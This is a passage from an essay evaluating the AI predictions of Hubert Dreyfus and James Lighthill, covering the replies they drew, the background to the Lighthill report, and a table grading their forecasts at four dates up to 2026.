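Muehlhauser got the impression from Pamela McCorduck's history that Dreyfus argued badly, knew little about AI and deserved to be ignored. Armstrong and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite in 2014. They called his predictions "astoundingly prescient", especially for someone with no background in computing, and thought he was often right for the right reasons. In their view, his main fault was to push his predictions to extremes. By 2014 digital computers could beat anyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

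They also thought that a reader in 1965 would have had good reason to doubt Dreyfus, since he was an outsider contradicting the field's experts. In their view, AI researchers at the time should at least have admitted that some of his analysis might be correct, and watched to see whether the cycle of success and disappointment continued.

When Armstrong posted the case study online as *AI prediction case study 2*, a commenter called Dreyfus a "stopped clock" who always answered "never". This is a serious objection. Only two of the nine products graded earlier from the 1973 study arrived on time, so someone who had said "not by then" every time would have been right about seven without knowing anything about AI. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had also given correct explanations, which is the right defence if the explanations hold up.

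Dreyfus's explanation of why translation was hard for computers has held up. He saw that a translator needs knowledge of the world that nobody can list in advance, and wrote that the only solution was to program a computer "to learn about the world". Today's translation programs do something like this by learning from enormous amounts of text. But two pages later he dismissed learning as a way round the problem, because learning a language already required the human abilities that computers lacked.

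Dreyfus's explanation for chess was mostly wrong. He thought strong play required the human ability to focus on promising parts of the board, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely without it, by searching faster. John McCarthy made a similar mistake when he wrote that master-level play would probably have to wait for programs that could handle general patterns. In 2017, however, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero beat a leading conventional program while examining only about a thousandth as many positions per second. By playing against itself, it had learned which moves were worth considering. Dreyfus had described a useful ability, but he was wrong to think that a digital computer could not have it.

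Muehlhauser had expected to agree with the unfavourable view of Dreyfus, because he doubted that a philosopher with a dissertation on Heidegger would have much to say about computers. After reading Dreyfus's 1965 report, he sided firmly with Armstrong and colleagues and found its criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". But he did not go through the arguments one by one, and he admitted that he could never know what he would have thought of the report without knowing what happened in the following fifty years.

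A reader in 2016 knew that rule-based AI had disappointed and that computers still struggled with conversation, so the report's passages on ambiguity stood out. Someone reading it in 2026, after using a language model, is more likely to notice its claim that digital computers cannot tolerate ambiguity at all.

### Lighthill's three categories

Lighthill was an authority on fluid flow and held the Cambridge chair that had once been Newton's. In 1972 the head of Britain's Science Research Council asked him for an outsider's view of AI, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divided the field into three categories:

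- **A, advanced automation:** machines that replace people at particular tasks, such as reading handwriting, translating or assembling products.
- **C, computer-based study of the central nervous system:** models that help psychologists and biologists understand brains.
- **B, the bridge:** robots and programs that imitate human abilities in artificial settings, such as a table of toy blocks. He thought this work could be justified mainly by what it contributed to A and C.

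Lighthill saw respectable, if disappointing, progress in A and C. He thought B was failing, and that without it there was no good reason to treat AI as a single field.

Lighthill wrote that no part of AI had made the major impact that researchers had promised. He mainly blamed the "combinatorial explosion". If a chess player has 30 possible moves at each turn, there are 900 ways to play the next two moves and 729 million ways to play the next six. A computer 30 times as fast can look only one move further ahead. Lighthill argued that programs escaped this problem only when people gave them detailed knowledge of a particular subject, as DENDRAL's builders had. He therefore expected specialised programs to do well and general ones to fail. He admired Winograd's SHRDLU, but thought the explosion would prevent its methods from being extended far beyond its world of blocks.

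To show that scientists were still making wild promises, Lighthill cited letters from several he did not name. They suggested that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge could arrive in the 1980s, and that machines could be more intelligent than people by 2000. The letters were real evidence of optimism, but most respondents to Michie's poll of the same year were far more cautious.

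Lighthill made fairly specific forecasts. He wrote that recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of reach" and that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". He thought the outlook for commercially valuable translation was poor, and saw "negligible hope" of robots approaching human coordination of hand and eye. He judged that the best chess programs played like experienced amateurs and that masters beat them easily. He considered the 1970s the wrong decade to start work on teaching programs that used ordinary language. He also agreed with the researchers who thought that a general system able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge was unrealistic in the twentieth century. He expected AI to split up over the next 25 years, as its useful parts joined engineering, psychology and biology. He declined to speculate beyond 2000, so many of his forecasts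 have clear deadlines.

### Replies to Lighthill

McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* objected that Lighthill's three categories left no room for AI's main subject, the study of how to represent information and solve problems, whether the solver was a person, an animal or a machine. Lighthill had pointed out that engineers using conventional methods had already built a system that landed aircraft better than human pilots. McCarthy answered that this system relied on radio signals and a clear runway, and that a system that had to find a dirt strip and avoid the cows on it would need AI. He also denied that the combinatorial explosion was a recent discovery, since researchers had been looking for ways to reduce it from the beginning.

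McCarthy accepted part of Lighthill's charge that AI had not kept its promises, but rejected the conclusion that the field had no subject of its own. He conceded that researchers often announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how, and that inventors of supposedly universal problem-solving schemes had published predictions that failed. He called AI "only moderately successful" so far.

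The research council published the report in 1973 in a collection by Lighthill and colleagues, which also included a reply and comments by other scientists, including Michie. One commentator, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, proposed the name "cognitive science" for research that used ideas from computing to understand the mind. Such research was close to the "bridge" work that Lighthill thought was failing, and within a few years cognitive science had its own journal and society.

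In the same year, Michie and McCarthy debated with Lighthill on television. Michie showed his laboratory's robot, Freddy, assembling a toy from a heap of parts, and argued that it was important because the same system could learn to assemble something else. McCarthy later recalled pointing out that scientists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill, the expert on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. Other researchers kept studying it and made considerable progress, so Lighthill was too ready to abandon turbulence as well as AI.

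Michie was still angry in *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990). He wrote that Lighthill had asked to see Freddy in 1972 but had not wanted the project's leaders to operate it or explain it to him. He contrasted Lighthill with the chairman of the ALPAC committee, who knew the technical area he was judging. In a 1986 interview, Lighthill had said his mission was "damping down the enthusiasm" for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists. Michie thought this was nonsense, because AI existed where the study of thinking met the study of computing.

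Michie gave a good example. Psychologists knew that people often cannot describe a skill they have practised for years. A typist can type the alphabet in seconds but may need several minutes to label the keys on a blank diagram. Yet many builders of expert systems relied on interviewing specialists. Michie reported that firms did better when they worked out the rules from specialists' recorded decisions, and one such firm had built a system of more than 30,000 rules for Siemens. Some knowledge of psychology could have saved the others a lot of money. Michie was hardly neutral, since he had lost his robot project because of the report and was an expert on working out rules from examples. Even so, his example shows that the bridge could be useful.

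### Why the council wanted a report

According to Michie, the Science Research Council already had an official review of computing in June 1972, which recommended more support for machine intelligence. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, requested Lighthill's report on his own initiative. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) found that the council had steered this apparently independent report in advance. It also traced Lighthill's criticism to his career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems.

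The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) follows Agar and calls the steer "quite a strong" one, but is uncertain how much influence it had. The steer is a reason not to treat Lighthill's judgement as independent, though it doesn't affect whether his forecasts came true. Agar also found that Lighthill already believed research should serve practical problems. If that is right, his low opinion of category B was partly a judgement about what science is for, which later events can't prove right or wrong.

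Michie blamed the report for driving British researchers abroad, which raises the possibility that Lighthill's forecast of decline helped cause the decline. Martin Lam, whose article Michie was answering, thought the report could not have been self-fulfilling because so much AI research was going on worldwide. Lam has the better argument about the forecast itself, because Lighthill was predicting the future of AI worldwide. But that does not answer Michie's complaint about the damage in Britain.

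### Grades at four dates

The grades in the table are new. The first three rows cover claims Dreyfus made in 1965, and the others cover claims Lighthill made in 1972.

| Claim | About 1980 | About 2000 | About 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based programs will not lead to general intelligence | Disputed | Right | Right | Right |
| People will always win some chess games against computers | Right | Right, but only just | Wrong | Wrong |
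| Digital computers cannot cope with ordinary language | Right | Right | Doubtful | Wrong |
| Handwriting is out of reach | Right | Wrong for cheques and addresses | Wrong | Wrong |
| No general learning system with a large body of knowledge before 2001 | Not yet due | Right | Right | Right |
| Robots will not approach human hand-eye coordination | Right | Right | Right | Doubtful |
| AI will split up by 1997 | Not yet due | Partly right | Partly right | Partly right |

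In 2000 a judge could have called only one of these seven claims wrong, and only for certain kinds of handwriting. The chess claim still held because Kasparov had won a game against Deep Blue in 1997. Free translation on the web was poor enough to support what Dreyfus had said about language. By 2026 three of the seven claims had clearly failed.

Lighthill's record has held up better than Dreyfus's, partly because he claimed less. He forecast that nobody would build a general learning system with a large body of knowledge before 2001, and nobody did. Later machines can't change that result, whereas a claim that something will never happen can fail after looking right for decades and can never be finally confirmed. Lighthill's forecasts about handwriting and robots had no dates and have held up less well.

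Dreyfus's claim about language held for about fifty years. It would have been very useful to a funder in 1965 who was considering ten-year grants for automatic translation, but bad advice for someone deciding whether digital computers could ever do the job. People who praise Dreyfus often cite his accuracy over those decades as if it showed he was also right about what computers could ever do.

Michie made the opposite mistake with the forecast that AI would split up, by judging it too early. He wrote in 1990 that events had not borne it out, but the forecast ran until 1997. By then, researchers in speech, vision and robotics had their own conferences and methods, and many avoided the name "artificial intelligence", although AI still had its own departments and journals. Since about 2012, neural networks have brought much of this work together again. This happened too late to count against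 the forecast, but it does count against Lighthill's advice, because neural networks were inspired by the brain.

### Recent defences of Dreyfus

Dreyfus has become popular again. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* criticizes the revival, compares its tone to that of a conspiracy theory in which the truth was there all along, and recommends Papert's reply. But there is a better case for Dreyfus than the claim that he foresaw today's difficulties.

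The case for Hubert Dreyfus begins with a passage from Claude Shannon that he quoted in 1965. Shannon suggested that language and pattern recognition might need a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", and in which no single component had a simple function. This is a good description of a neural network. In a 1988 essay in the journal *Daedalus*, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus contrasted researchers who tried to build minds out of symbols and logic with those who imitated nerve cells and relied on learning. The second approach eventually produced today's language models. Hubert Dreyfus's defenders can fairly say that AI made its greatest advances after giving up much of what he had attacked.

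This supports Dreyfus's criticism of the methods but not his claim about the machines, because neural networks run on digital computers. The brothers also doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared human needs and had a human-like body. Language models have no bodies, yet they can discuss almost any subject in ordinary language. Some defenders reply that the models do not really understand what they write. That may be true, but in 1965 Dreyfus set aside whether machines were conscious and asked how a digital computer could be programmed to behave.

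Others point to the models' remaining faults, some of which Dreyfus would have recognised. In Epoch AI's tests, leading models had trouble picking out key findings. This is close to the problem of telling the essential from the inessential, which Dreyfus considered a uniquely human ability. However, the models can often do this, though less well than a good researcher. Papert complained in 1968 that Dreyfus always asked whether computers could do something and never how well. Defenders who believe the gap is permanent should name a task they expect no digital computer to do, and say how well a machine would have to do it to prove them wrong.
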